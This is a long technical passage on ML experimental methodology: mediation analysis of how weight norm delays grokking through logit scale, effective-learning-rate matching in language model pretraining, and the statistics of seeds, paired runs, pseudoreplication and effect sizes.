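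Those four were close copies of the real vector. The cosine of the angle between each of them and the real vector was between 0.80 and 0.93, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means orthogonal. Shuffling labels can leave much of the real direction in place. The real vector is the average of many differences between paired examples, and shuffling reverses the sign of about half of them. This cancels most of the real direction, but also most of everything else. The leftover part along the real direction and the total length both shrink as 1/√n with the number of pairs n, so their ratio stays about the same as n grows. About a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one, while for purely random vectors the standard deviation of the cosine was only 0.014.

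An overlap like this might explain the shuffled-label result in subliminal learning. Penalizing the shuffled-label direction also cut movement along the owl direction by 77%, so the control may have contained part of the treatment. Reporting the cosine between a control and the treatment would make such cases easy to spot. A random direction has the opposite weakness, because it differs so much from the treatment that outperforming it is little evidence about which nearby directions would also work.

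One possible control for the mixing experiment on grokking is to add random noise to the representations, scaled to change the outputs as much as mixing does. If the noise delayed grokking equally while the entropy fell on its usual schedule, the delay under mixing would probably be due to the disturbance rather than the entropy.

If a treatment works by changing the outputs, a control that matches the change in outputs can remove part of the effect under study. Luo and colleagues reduce this problem by measuring disruption on prompts unrelated to the target behaviour. This isn't possible with modular addition, because every pair of numbers belongs to the task.

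## Finding what the weight norm acts through

Clamping the weight norm at a higher value delays grokking. Multiplying every weight by a common factor to raise the norm also enlarges the logits and makes each AdamW step smaller relative to the weights, and either change could cause the delay. To test a suspected mediator, an experimenter changes the cause, brings the mediator back to its old value by separate means, and measures how much of the effect disappears. Researchers ran this test in 2026 on the logit scale in grokking and on the effective learning rate in language model pretraining, and in each case most of the effect disappeared.

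### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose a drug causes headaches, so patients on the drug also take aspirin, and aspirin affects the disease too. The drug then affects the disease partly through aspirin and partly by other routes. Pearl (2013) uses this example in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, to define several effects that are easy to confuse.

Let T(n, ℓ) be the grokking time of a network with weight norm n and logit scale ℓ, and let ℓ(n) be the logit scale that the network reaches by itself at norm n. The experimenter raises the norm from n₀ to n₁. Each effect is an average over runs.

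| Effect | Definition |
|---|---|
| Total | T(n₁, ℓ(n₁)) − T(n₀, ℓ(n₀)) |
| Controlled direct, at a chosen ℓ | T(n₁, ℓ) − T(n₀, ℓ) |
| Natural direct | T(n₁, ℓ(n₀)) − T(n₀, ℓ(n₀)) |
| Natural indirect | T(n₀, ℓ(n₁)) − T(n₀, ℓ(n₀)) |

To measure a controlled direct effect, the experimenter sets the logit scale to the same value for every run in both arms. For the natural direct effect, each run instead has the logit scale it would have had at the baseline norm. Pearl illustrates the difference with a patient who takes aspirin only when on a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because this patient takes no aspirin without the drug, and the drug alone does nothing. If the experimenter gives aspirin in both arms, the drug works and the controlled direct effect is not zero. There is no controlled indirect effect, because fixing the mediator at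 any value leaves the direct route open.

Robins and Greenland defined the natural direct effect in 1992 and called it the "pure direct effect" (recounted in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, 2015). In linear models, the controlled and natural direct effects are equal.

In linear models the natural direct and indirect effects also add up to the total. In general they do not, but Pearl proves that the total always splits in the way shown for the two-by-two design:

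total effect = [T(n₁, ℓ(n₀)) − T(n₀, ℓ(n₀))] + [T(n₁, ℓ(n₁)) − T(n₁, ℓ(n₀))].

The left bracket is the natural direct effect. The right bracket is the part of the effect that disappears when the experimenter raises the norm and then restores the logit scale. This part can differ from the natural indirect effect, which is the effect of raising the logit scale while the norm stays at its baseline.

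Natural effects are hard to measure in people, because the experimenter would have to observe the same patient with and without the drug. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* describes them as untestable by experiment, unlike controlled effects. Giving each person both treatments in turn helps only if the first has no lasting influence, which *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) considers a strong assumption for surveys. Neural network training easily satisfies this assumption, because a second run can start from the same seed with nothing carried over from the first. An experimenter can record the mediator throughout a baseline run, then impose the recorded values on a run with the same seed and a different norm.

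### Dividing the logits by a temperature

Truong tested the logit scale in the two-layer network from the clamp experiments, on addition modulo 59 and modulo 97, with 12 seeds per arm. The network divides its logits z by a constant temperature τ before the softmax. Because τ is not a weight, raising it shrinks the logits that enter the loss without changing the weight norm.

Holding the norm 15% higher should multiply the logits by roughly 1.15³ ≈ 1.52, because each signal passes through three weight matrices. This estimate ignores biases and the shape of the activation function. Truong measured the logit scale as the average length of the vector z/τ over all input pairs and seeds, at the median grokking step. The scale rose by a factor of 1.44 at modulus 59 and 1.36 at modulus 97. The table gives median grokking times in steps, with the norm as a multiple of w_c, the norm at which free runs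 grok.

| Held norm | τ | Steps, modulus 59 | Logit scale | Steps, modulus 97 | Logit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 3,675 | 23.9 | 1,775 | 31.7 |
| 1.15 | 1.00 | 12,600 | 34.3 | 6,050 | 43.0 |
| 1.15 | 1.15 | 9,100 | 29.5 | 4,200 | 38.8 |
| 1.15 | 1.30 | 6,825 | 26.5 | 3,050 | 35.1 |
| 1.15 | 1.50 | 4,700 | 23.1 | 2,188 | 31.5 |
| 1.15 | 1.70 | 3,450 | 20.9 | 1,762 | 29.1 |

At the raised norm, temperature alone moves the grokking time across the whole range between the two norms and slightly below the baseline. To find the time at a matched logit scale, Truong interpolates. At modulus 59 the baseline scale of 23.87 lies between the 23.13 measured at τ = 1.50 and the 26.50 measured at τ = 1.30, about 22% of the way up. The matching time is therefore 4,700 + 0.22 × 2,125 ≈ 5,170 steps, and the share of the delay that disappears, which Truong calls the recovery fraction,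 is

(12,600 − 5,170) / (12,600 − 3,675) = 0.83.

The same calculation gives 0.89 at modulus 97. Matching the logits with the predicted factor of 1.52 instead of the measured logit scale would give a temperature of about 1.5. The fractions at that temperature are 0.89 and 0.90, so the result does not depend much on the matching method.

The matching is essential because a higher temperature also speeds up grokking at the baseline norm, from 3,675 steps to 1,700 at τ = 1.7. Anything that speeds up grokking can offset the effect of a high norm without being the route by which the norm acts. For instance, a higher learning rate sped up grokking at this norm in the clamp experiments by Truong and colleagues. The relevant quantity is the delay that remains when the logit scale returns exactly to its baseline value.

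Truong's fraction compares the total effect with a controlled direct effect, because all seeds share one temperature and only their average logit scale matches the baseline. *Previous antiretroviral drug use compromises standard first-line HIV therapy* calls a ratio of this form the "proportion eliminated". To estimate the natural direct effect, Truong would have needed to adjust the temperature during each run so that its logit scale followed that of the baseline run with the same seed. This would also match the scales throughout the run, whereas the current match holds at the moment of grokking but may not hold earlier on the plateau.

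### Steps or factors

On a logarithmic scale the same three times give a smaller share:

ln(12,600 / 5,170) / ln(12,600 / 3,675) = 0.72.

At modulus 97 the share falls from 0.89 to 0.81. The change of scale matters more than the variation between seeds, which gives a 95% interval of only 0.82 to 0.85 around the figure of 0.83. (The interval also leaves out any error in matching the logits.)

At modulus 59, the higher norm makes grokking take 3.43 times as long. Restoring the logit scale cuts that time by a factor of 2.44, leaving it 1.41 times the baseline. If changing the logit scale has the same proportional effect at both norms, its share of the slowdown in steps depends on the starting norm. Raising only the logit scale at the baseline norm would lengthen the time from 3,675 steps to about 8,960, which is 59% of the total increase. Lowering it at the raised norm removes 83% of the increase.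 On a logarithmic scale, the share is 72% either way. An arm at the baseline norm with a temperature below 1 would test the predicted slowdown there, but Truong's temperatures start at 1.

Other arms suggest that the factors roughly multiply. Truong also combined four norms with three temperatures, and some of these arms happen to have nearly equal logit scales but norms that differ by 0.10 w_c. In four such pairs at modulus 97, the higher norm delayed grokking by 175 to 400 steps. The delay was longer when grokking was slow, but the increase was always between 14% and 18%. In two pairs at modulus 59, the increases were 13% and 16%. When logit scales are not matched, the same rise in norm more than doubles the time to grok.

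A logarithmic scale therefore suits these data better. It also fits the delay law, in which each equal rise in the norm multiplies the grokking time by the same factor. Accelerated failure time models likewise describe effects as factors that multiply the time to an event. *Mediation Analysis with Survival Outcomes* (Gelfand, MacKinnon and colleagues, 2016) compares these models with another approach to mediation. The difference in steps is still the right measure of how much training a lower logit scale would save.

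Not every formula built from ratios gives a logarithmic share. *Association between socioeconomic status and cardiovascular disease by sex* splits the total time ratio into a direct ratio times an indirect ratio, and defines the proportion mediated as

direct × (indirect − 1) / (total − 1).

With 1.41, 2.44 and 3.43 this comes to 0.83 again, because the formula turns the ratios back into differences. A reported share is hard to interpret without its formula. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* also warns that when the cause and the mediator interact, subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total does not give a meaningful indirect effect. Here the interaction is strong when measured in steps but weak when measured in logarithms.

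### Other ways the temperature could work

Raising the temperature τ from 1.0 to 1.7 cut the grokking time by thousands of steps but slightly slowed memorization, from 175 steps to 200 at modulus 59 and from 200 to 250 at modulus 97. Dividing the logits also changes the gradients, which could speed up training in general, but then the network should have memorized its training pairs sooner too. The size of the gradients is also an unlikely explanation because AdamW rescales them, so shrinking them all by a constant factor has little effect.

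Saturation may slow the network by changing how much each example contributes to the gradient. Once the softmax is nearly saturated, an example's contribution is roughly proportional to exp(−m), where m is the lead of the correct logit over its closest rival. An example with a lead of 10 contributes about 7 times as much as one with a lead of 12. If all logits grow by half, the ratio becomes about 20. Larger logits would therefore concentrate the gradient on a few examples, and AdamW's rescaling would not undo that. This could be tested by recording how many examples account for most of the gradient at each of several temperatures.

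Under squared error, unlike cross-entropy, larger logits do not keep lowering the loss, because the loss is lowest when outputs match fixed target values. At modulus 59, the logit scale stayed between 0.93 and 1.04 across the arms, since the network compensates for a higher temperature by producing larger raw outputs. Raising the norm by 15% still slowed grokking, but only by a factor of 1.89 at modulus 59 and 1.66 at modulus 97. Truong concludes that the norm acts mainly through the logit scale under cross-entropy and through some other route under squared error.

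In the squared-error runs at modulus 59, raising the temperature τ to 1.7 shortened grokking from 2,225 steps to 1,550, even though the logit scale barely changed and memorization took almost as long as before. The temperature must therefore affect grokking in some way that the measured logit scale does not capture, and a similar effect could account for part of the 0.83 under cross-entropy. Truong declines to interpret the unexplained speedup, because with squared error the temperature also changes how large the raw outputs must be to match their targets.

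In a transformer without layer normalization, temperature had a large effect on grokking time, but the measured logit scale predicted that time poorly. Raising the norm increased the time from 1,238 steps to 16,112, and a temperature of 1.7 brought it back down to 3,462. The logit scale was 208 in the baseline arm and 165 in the much slower arm. Truong attributes this to erratic growth of the logits and gives no recovery fraction. The transformer result confirms that something other than the norm controls much of the delay, but the evidence that this is the logit scale comes from the two-layer network.

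Rounding errors do not explain the temperature result, because Truong found no softmax collapse at this norm in either 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. Collapse did appear at 1.25 times w_c, where the 32-bit networks with collapse grokked sooner than the 64-bit ones. Truong argues that this collapse further supports the saturation account because it is the extreme form of saturation, but saturation is supposed to delay grokking. The comparison between 32-bit and 64-bit networks is better evidence about which norms are safe to study in 32-bit arithmetic than about the mediator.

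### Why a single curve is weaker evidence

When Truong plotted the grokking times for all 12 combinations of norm and temperature against the logit scale, the times fell close to one curve. The logit scale explains 97% of the variance in the logarithm of the grokking time at both moduli. The norm alone explains about 41%, and adding it to the logit scale raises the 97% by only one or two percentage points.

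This is weaker evidence of cause than the recovery fraction of 0.83, though it looks more impressive. The experimenter sets the norm and the temperature, but the logit scale is an outcome of training, and Truong measures it at the moment of grokking. A network that groks late has had more time to enlarge its logits, even at a fixed norm, by changing the direction of its weights. A high logit scale could therefore be an effect of late grokking as well as a cause. Truong acknowledges the problem and bases the causal claim on the temperature experiment. The interpolation behind the recovery fraction uses the same measurement, so the objection also applies to the exact value of 0.83, but not to the fall from 12,600 steps to 3,450 at a fixed norm.

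The curve also holds only for the kinds of change used to fit it. The runs in which Truong shifted part of a fixed total norm from the embedding to the output layer do not follow it. At modulus 97, the largest shift cut the grokking time from 1,975 steps to 1,150, while the logit scale stayed at about 32.5. So although the logit scale carries most of the effect of the total norm, it does not determine the grokking time by itself. Truong suggests that the shift alters what the embedding can represent.

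### Matching the effective learning rate in pretraining

In language model pretraining, where a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, the leading candidate is the size of each step relative to the weights. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled*, show why this could matter. Suppose a group of weights has norm r and the optimizer adds ηu to it, where u is the update before scaling by the learning rate. For small steps, the direction of the weights changes by approximately

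(η / r) u⊥

where u⊥ is the part of u at right angles to the weights. If the size of the weights does not affect the output, doubling the norm and the learning rate together therefore leaves the training path almost unchanged under an optimizer such as AdamW.

Transformers satisfy this condition only partly. A residual connection adds a layer's output to its input, so larger weights in the layer give its output more influence on the sum. Larger weights in the output layer also scale up the logits directly. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Zheng et al., 2026) therefore tests experimentally whether the ratio of learning rate to norm is enough to predict the loss.

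They took a reference run A and recorded the ratio γₖ = ηₖᴬ / ‖Wₖᴬ‖ for its weight matrices at each step k. They then gave run B a different learning rate and rescaled its matrices after every step to the norm

‖Wₖᴮ‖ = ηₖᴮ / γₖ.

For example, if a matrix in A has norm 50 at a learning rate of 0.001, the same matrix in B must have norm 100 at a learning rate of 0.002. The runs shared their initial weights and data order, and the matching began from the same state after a warm-up period. In the main experiment, the reference run's learning rate stayed constant for most of training and then decayed. In the matched runs, the learning rate rose steadily, fell steadily or oscillated.

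The resulting loss curves nearly coincided. Liu and colleagues measured the average absolute gap between the smoothed training losses of each matched run and its reference. They made 26 comparisons, covering models with 124 million to about a billion parameters, three text collections and three optimizers. The median gap was 0.0025 and the largest was 0.0049. Changing only the seed for the initial weights of one model produced an average gap of 0.011, and changing only the data order produced 0.016. But the matched runs shared seeds with their references, so a fairer comparison is with runs that also share those seeds but differ in the ratio.

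### Weight decay and fixed norms

Two further tests by Liu and colleagues provide that comparison. They trained one model with weight decay of 0.1 and one without, and at the same learning rates the losses differed substantially. They then repeated the run without decay, adjusting only its learning rate at each step so that the ratio followed that of the run with decay. The average gap between the losses fell to 0.0048, although the norms still differed. The adjusted run's learning rate had to climb to about 0.04 to keep up with its growing norm. The losses also stayed close when they instead adjusted the run with decay to follow the ratio of the run without it.

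This design is closer than the temperature experiment to measuring a natural effect as Pearl defines it. The experimenter records the mediator in one run and imposes it, step by step, on a run with the same seed and a different treatment. The small gap that remains is a natural direct effect of weight decay on the loss. Testing both directions is useful because a direct effect could be small at one setting of the mediator and large at another.

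The other test compared Hyperball, which fixes both the norm of each weight matrix and the size of its updates, with a run that used weight decay instead. After Liu and colleagues matched the ratio, the average gap was 0.0012 in one direction and 0.0025 in the reverse. The 0.0012 figure excludes the steps before 7,500, when the curves had not yet come together.

Yu and colleagues made a similar comparison on a larger scale, with a model of 4.7 billion parameters that uses 110 million of them for each token. They compared weight decay with weight-normalized training, which resets each group of weights to a fixed norm after every step. The fixed norm led to a lower final loss (1.740 against 1.753) when the learning rate fell gradually, but a higher one when the rate stayed constant until late in training. The ratio of step size to weight norm explains the reversal. At a constant learning rate,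 the norm grows under weight decay, so the steps shrink relative to the weights, while a fixed norm keeps their relative size at its peak.

They matched the ratio in two ways. First, they replayed the norms of the weight-decay run in the other run at the same learning rate, which left a final gap below 0.0002. But this equalizes the norm and the learning rate separately, so the two runs follow almost the same procedure. As with the clamp, rescaling nearly cancels weight decay's own shrinking of the weights. The tiny gap confirms that cancellation but is little evidence about the ratio. Second, they kept the fixed norm and changed the learning rate, so that the runs had only the ratio in common. This left a gap of several thousandths, which is small compared with the differences between seeds that Liu and colleagues measured, but not negligible compared with the original difference of 0.013.

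Matching also worked in the opposite direction. Yu and colleagues designed a new learning rate schedule for fixed norms that lowered the final loss by about 0.01 compared with the usual schedule. When they gave a weight-decay run the same sequence of ratios, its loss followed the improved curve.

Liu and colleagues separated the ratio from the norm in another way. Models with weight decay often start with a higher loss than models without it but reach a lower loss late in training. Liu and colleagues kept the norm close to that of a run with decay of 0.3 at first, then made it grow faster. The final loss was lower than with ordinary weight decay, whereas a faster-growing norm should have reduced the benefit if a small norm were the cause. In their account, large relative steps early on speed up learning but add noise to the weights, and small relative steps at the end let the noise fade.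 A faster-growing norm helps late in training because it makes the relative steps smaller.

They also used four runs without Hyperball to fit a formula that predicts the loss from the sequence of step sizes. On two Hyperball runs, its typical error was 0.021 with the effective learning rate and 0.251 with the plain learning rate. This twelvefold difference overstates the benefit of using the effective learning rate, because the learning rate in Hyperball is already relative to the norm and so has a different meaning from the one in the fitted runs. Four new runs without Hyperball are a fairer test, and on those the error was 0.013 with the effective learning rate and 0.024 with the plain one.

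### Where matching works less well

The ratio predicts the loss less accurately in some architectures. The models of Liu and colleagues normalize the queries and keys, the vectors that determine the attention weights. Removing this normalization raised the average gap from 0.0023 to 0.0052. When they also held constant the gains, the adjustable multipliers in the remaining normalization layers, the gap rose to 0.018, larger than the gaps between seeds. Holding the gains constant also broke the match in the weight decay test. In small image classifiers, the same changes raised the gap only from 0.0032 to 0.0065.

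The result for the gains is surprising. Fixing them makes the network's output depend less on the scale of its parameters, so the match should have improved if it came from scale invariance alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network compensates for changes in scale as it trains, which takes time. Adjustable gains would help, since a gain can grow when the weights after it shrink. In another experiment that fits this explanation, they made the learning rate and the norm oscillate together, so that the ratio followed the same schedule as before. The average gap was 0.0028 with two cycles over the whole of training and 0.0075 with 32 cycles. The extra error oscillated at the imposed frequency and did not build up, as expected if the network compensated with a lag.

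Liu and colleagues limit their claim to the loss. Models with the same loss curve may still differ in their internal representations or in how well they do on other tasks.

### Two mediators for one norm

The findings about grokking and pretraining are compatible, because a change in norm affects both the logits and the relative step size, and the setting determines which effect matters more.

The clamp experiments on modular addition allow a rough test of whether the norm acts through the step size. To keep the effective learning rate constant when the norm rises by 15%, the learning rate must also rise by 15%. At the raised norm, doubling the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.002 reduced the time to grok from 13,426 steps to 12,317, so a 15% increase would shorten it by roughly 230 steps. Raising the norm had added about 9,350 steps, so the recovery fraction for the effective learning rate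 is around 2%, compared with 83% for the logit scale at the same modulus.

This is partly because the pretrained models have normalization layers, which weaken the link between the weight norm and the logits, while the two-layer network has none.

The task also matters. Each addition problem has one right answer, so nothing in the training data limits the logits. The softmax is already close to saturation when the long wait for generalization begins, so a further increase in the logits can delay generalization by thousands of steps. Text is less predictable, and a model that is too confident about the next token has a higher loss. The final training loss of 1.74 in the experiments by Yu and colleagues corresponds to a typical probability of exp(−1.74) ≈ 0.18 for the correct token, far from saturation. The text therefore determines a best logit scale, much as the targets do under squared error,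 and training tends to restore that scale if a change in the norm disturbs it.

The outcomes also differ. Liu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues mainly compared training losses, whereas the grokking experiments measure how long a network takes to generalize, and most of that time passes after the training loss is close to zero. A ratio that predicts training loss well may therefore not predict how long generalization takes.

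If this explanation is right, the relative step size should matter more for grokking in transformers with layer normalization. Evidence from such networks suggests that it does. Truong and colleagues found that the total norm lost much of its influence there, and Lyle and colleagues found that raising the learning rate could trigger grokking. An experiment could measure both routes in one of these networks by matching the ratio of learning rate to norm and separately varying the temperature.

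## Seeds, paired runs and the size of an effect

Runs in two arms can differ because of the intervention or because of chance, and in grokking chance alone has a large effect. In their entropy study, Truong and colleagues trained five networks with identical settings except for the seed, and these took between 9,200 and 26,500 steps to generalize. A researcher who compares one treated run with one untreated run could easily miss a treatment that halves the grokking time, or see such an effect where there is none.

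### The run as the unit of evidence

Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, illustrates the counting problem with a computer networking example. Someone who simulates one network once and records the delays of a million packets has observed one experimental unit a million times. Because all the delays share one network layout and one seed, they describe that simulation precisely but give very little information about the next one. Krishnamachari advises researchers to reduce each independent run to one number and calculate statistics across those numbers.

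The statistical unit in a training experiment is normally the complete run. Saving more checkpoints gives more detail about one run, but finding out what would have happened with different initial weights requires another run. Each run contributes one number, usually the grokking time in grokking experiments and the final loss in pretraining.

### What a seed changes

A seed starts a random number generator, and what the generator controls depends on the code. In the clamp experiments and in Howe's, the seed sets the initial weights and the choice of training pairs. Data order doesn't vary, because every training step uses all the training data. The entropy study trains on batches of 512 examples, so their order is another source of chance.

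*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public set of repeated language model runs, with ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed changes the initial weights and the contents of the batches. Even the training sequences differ between seeds, because the software shuffles documents before cutting them into sequences. At each size, final accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds. But the runs agreed only moderately on individual questions, with a Cohen's κ of about 0.5 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so networks with the same score can behave quite differently.

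Two of the ten largest models were outliers, with sudden spikes in the loss and lower accuracy, while none of the 40 smaller models were. A researcher who had run only three of those ten seeds would have had a 47% chance of missing both outliers and reporting a misleadingly small spread.

Reported spreads often cover only some sources of randomness. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, varied the initial weights across seeds but kept the batch order fixed. According to the paper, varying the order would probably widen its standard deviations. This could matter a good deal, because in the pretraining experiments of Liu and colleagues, changing the data order moved the training loss more than changing the initial weights did. Part of that extra movement probably comes from the batches, since two runs with different orders train on different text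 at any given step.

Seed noise also depends on the outcome measured. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that, across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters, accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly, even when the data order stayed fixed. The models' average success at predicting text was relatively stable. For validation loss, *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found a standard deviation of 0.0027 across five runs of a small model. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained a larger model on three different samples of text and found standard deviations from 0.0002 to 0.0032, depending on the batch size. However, three runs give a very rough estimate of a standard deviation. Even if the noise follows a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the estimate to six times it.

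The error bar on a benchmark score usually reflects the limited number of test questions, not the variation between training seeds. When *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated its fine-tuning with new seeds, the variation between runs was roughly twice as large as that error bar.

Hardware can add variation that no seed controls. Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum can affect the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors may add long lists of numbers in an order that changes from run to run. Some setups can still repeat a run exactly. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, trained small classifiers twice with the same seeds on one graphics card and found no difference in accuracy. Du uses these comparisons to check for false alarms, but they can't test for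 them because identical runs don't differ by the noise that could cause one. A real check would compare runs with the same settings but different seeds.

Choosing a seed after seeing the results makes noise look like an improvement. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small image classifier with 10,000 seeds. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Picard notes that computer vision researchers widely regard a difference as large as this range as significant. The extremes are about as far apart as a bell curve would predict for 10,000 draws, so the best seed need not be special. Reporting the best of ten seeds would raise the reported accuracy by about 0.35 points on average.

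### Pairing runs by seed

Using the same seeds in both arms can remove much of this noise. Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome between seeds, assumed equal in the two arms, and let r be the correlation between the two outcomes for the same seed. With n seeds per arm, the variance of the mean difference is

Var = 2σ²(1 − r) / n.

Suppose σ is 5,000 steps and n is 10. If r = 0, the variance is 5 million and its square root, the standard error, is about 2,240 steps. If r = 0.8, the variance is 1 million and the standard error is 1,000 steps. Unpaired arms would need 50 seeds each to reach the same precision. If r is negative, pairing makes the comparison less precise.

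Du expects r to be positive because both methods do better on easy data splits and worse on hard ones, but does not measure it. Measuring it requires only the results for each seed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), language models first train on artificial strings of matched brackets and then on ordinary text. For three seeds, the average benchmark scores without the artificial data were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and the gains from adding it were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7. The correlation between the scores with and without the artificial data is therefore about 0.9, though this estimate is rough because it rests on three rounded results. Pairing cuts the standard error of the average gain from 0.18 to 0.07 points. On grammar, the paired differences in the same runs ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so the sign of the effect remained unclear even with pairing.

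The analysis must also use the pairs. In the entropy study, Truong and colleagues compared their arms with a test for independent groups, which ignores any pairing. Their norm-matched arm has 30 seeds and the baseline has ten, so at most ten of the norm-matched runs can be paired with a baseline run.

### Why paired runs drift apart

Two runs with the same seed start out identical, but a small intervention can send them along different paths. Each step of gradient descent multiplies a small difference between their weights by about 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the difference. Where the loss curves downward, h is negative and the difference grows. If ηh = −0.01, it grows by 1% per step, so a difference of one part in ten million, about the size of a 32-bit rounding error, becomes about as large as the weights themselves after roughly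 1,600 steps. The curvature changes during training, so growth would not stay this steady, but the example shows how rounding errors can eventually matter.

Separate paths lower r only if the outcome depends on the details of the path. In language model pretraining, the loss apparently depends very little on those details. In the model for which Liu and colleagues measured seed noise, the losses of matched runs with the same seeds differed by at most 0.0026 on average, compared with 0.011 when the seed for the initial weights changed. Since the typical gap between two runs is proportional to √(1 − r), this corresponds to an r of at least about 0.95.

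Grokking times can be much less predictable. In Howe's ten runs with the true grouping at full strength, the ratio of each run's grokking time to that of its untreated partner ranged from 0.36 to more than 1. The ratios would all be the same if the seed determined how quickly a run grokked and the treatment multiplied every grokking time by the same factor.

Forking a run helps keep r high. The experimenter trains one network to a chosen step, saves its complete state and continues from there in several arms. The saved state has to include the weights, the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data. Every arm then shares the luck from before the fork, and the arms have less time to diverge. Suppose luck before the fork contributes a standard deviation of 4,000 steps to the grokking time, and luck after it independently contributes 2,000.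 The correlation between arms is then 4,000² / (4,000² + 2,000²) = 0.8.

A fork can measure only what the intervention does after the fork. Branches from the same saved state are not independent runs. If the effect varies between states with standard deviation σ_D, averaging over n states leaves a variance of σ_D²/n, however many branches each state has. It helps to add a branch with a new data order but no intervention, which shows how far branches drift apart by chance. In full-batch training, where there is no data order to change, a tiny random change to the weights can serve the same purpose.

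### Many checkpoints from a few runs

False replication, or pseudoreplication, means treating repeated measurements of one unit as independent. The entropy study does this in several places. Truong and colleagues used about 1,430 checkpoints from ten runs to fit their curve for forecasting the time left until grokking. They report that the curve explains 54% of the variance, with a 95% interval of 51% to 57%. Such a narrow interval would be reasonable for more than a thousand independent observations, but these come from ten networks.

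A standard formula gives a sense of the overstatement. If N measurements come in groups of m, and two measurements from the same group have correlation ρ, then for estimating an average they are worth about

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With N = 1,436, m = 144 and ρ = 0.5, that is about 20. As ρ approaches 1, it falls to ten, the number of runs.

The same problem affects the study's correlation of −0.248 between weight norm and entropy. Its p-value of 4 × 10⁻²³ is close to what the usual formula gives when all 1,556 checkpoints are treated as independent. The reported 95% interval, −0.049 to 0.050, cannot be right because it does not contain the estimate. It matches the range in which the correlation would usually fall if weight norm and entropy were unrelated, again with 1,556 independent checkpoints.

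Truong and colleagues also correlated entropy with the growth of the wave pattern in five runs and combined the five p-values into one below 10⁻¹⁶⁸. Each of the five p-values treats successive checkpoints of a single run as independent. It is more informative to use one correlation per run. The five correlations are −0.86, −0.83, −0.76, −0.81 and −0.83, and the 95% interval for their mean is about −0.86 to −0.77. The association is therefore strong and consistent across these runs. It does not establish that either quantity affects the other, because two series that both trend during training can be correlated without any such effect, and more runs of the same kind would not change that.

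Pooling checkpoints also gives slow runs more weight. In the five-run experiment, the slowest run supplied 265 of the 713 checkpoints listed and the fastest supplied 92. If slow runs differ systematically from fast ones, the pooled result mostly describes the slow ones.

Truong and colleagues also tested their forecast on runs that weren't used to fit it, which treats the run as the unit of analysis. They fitted the curve to nine runs and predicted when the tenth would grok. One evaluation before grokking, the average error was 3.2% of the grokking time. Evaluations were 200 steps apart, so predicting that grokking would happen immediately would have been off by only about 1.4%. Accuracy thousands of steps earlier is a better measure of the method.

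Van der Wal and colleagues faced a similar limit despite having about 7,000 checkpoints. They assigned each checkpoint to one of five states and used the time a run spent in each state to predict its final accuracy. Each regression had only ten runs and about four free predictors, so random predictors would explain 44% of the variance in accuracy on average. For the four smaller model sizes, the regressions explained 75%, 64%, 41% and 3%, an average of 46%. The 99% for the largest size mostly reflects the two outliers, as the researchers recognize.

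Complete runs can also be false replicates if they share seeds. Howe's 30 runs with the true grouping use ten seeds, each at three strengths of the added loss. A seed with an awkward data split may do badly at all three, so the 30 outcomes are worth between 10 and 30 independent ones. Howe's test compares 22 successes in 30 runs with 0 in 20 and assumes that every run is independent. The difference would remain large under a stricter count, since at full strength eight of ten seeds grokked with the true grouping and none did with random groups.

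The same caution matters more for Howe's claim that controlling the norm prevents stalls. Howe compares 0 stalls in 40 runs with 6 in 20, but all 60 runs use the same ten seeds. Counting each seed's stalled runs with and without norm control, then comparing those counts across the ten seeds, would avoid this problem. Howe acknowledges that no single method clearly reduced stalls.

### Ways to express the size of an effect

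Krishnamachari recommends reporting an effect first in natural units, then as a percentage, with a confidence interval and the conditions under which it holds, and giving the test result last. The natural unit for grokking times is steps, but ratios often suit them better. Taking logarithms makes the ratios symmetrical. If one seed takes twice as long under a treatment and another takes half as long, the average ratio is 1.25, which suggests a slowdown, but the average log ratio is zero.

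The ratio of two medians can differ from the median of the per-seed ratios. With Howe's true grouping at full strength, the median time was 24,400 passes over the data, against 19,950 for plain training, a ratio of 1.22. But the median of the per-seed ratios was 0.80. The treatment sped up most seeds but slowed some severely, so it looks harmful by the first measure and helpful by the second. When effects are this uneven, a list of all ten ratios is more informative than either summary.

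Cohen's d divides the difference between two means by the pooled standard deviation:

d = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / s, where s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2).

In small samples, d is too large on average. Hedges' correction multiplies it by approximately 1 − 3 / [4(n₁ + n₂) − 9]. That factor is 0.96 for ten runs per arm and 0.80 for three.

In the entropy study, mixing the representations of neighbouring examples delayed grokking with d = 0.70 and ten runs per arm. Hedges' correction reduces this to 0.67. The approximate standard error of d is

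√[(n₁ + n₂) / (n₁n₂) + d² / (2(n₁ + n₂))] = √(0.2 + 0.012) = 0.46

so the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.6. The data are compatible with a slight speed-up, no effect or a delay of well over 11,000 steps.

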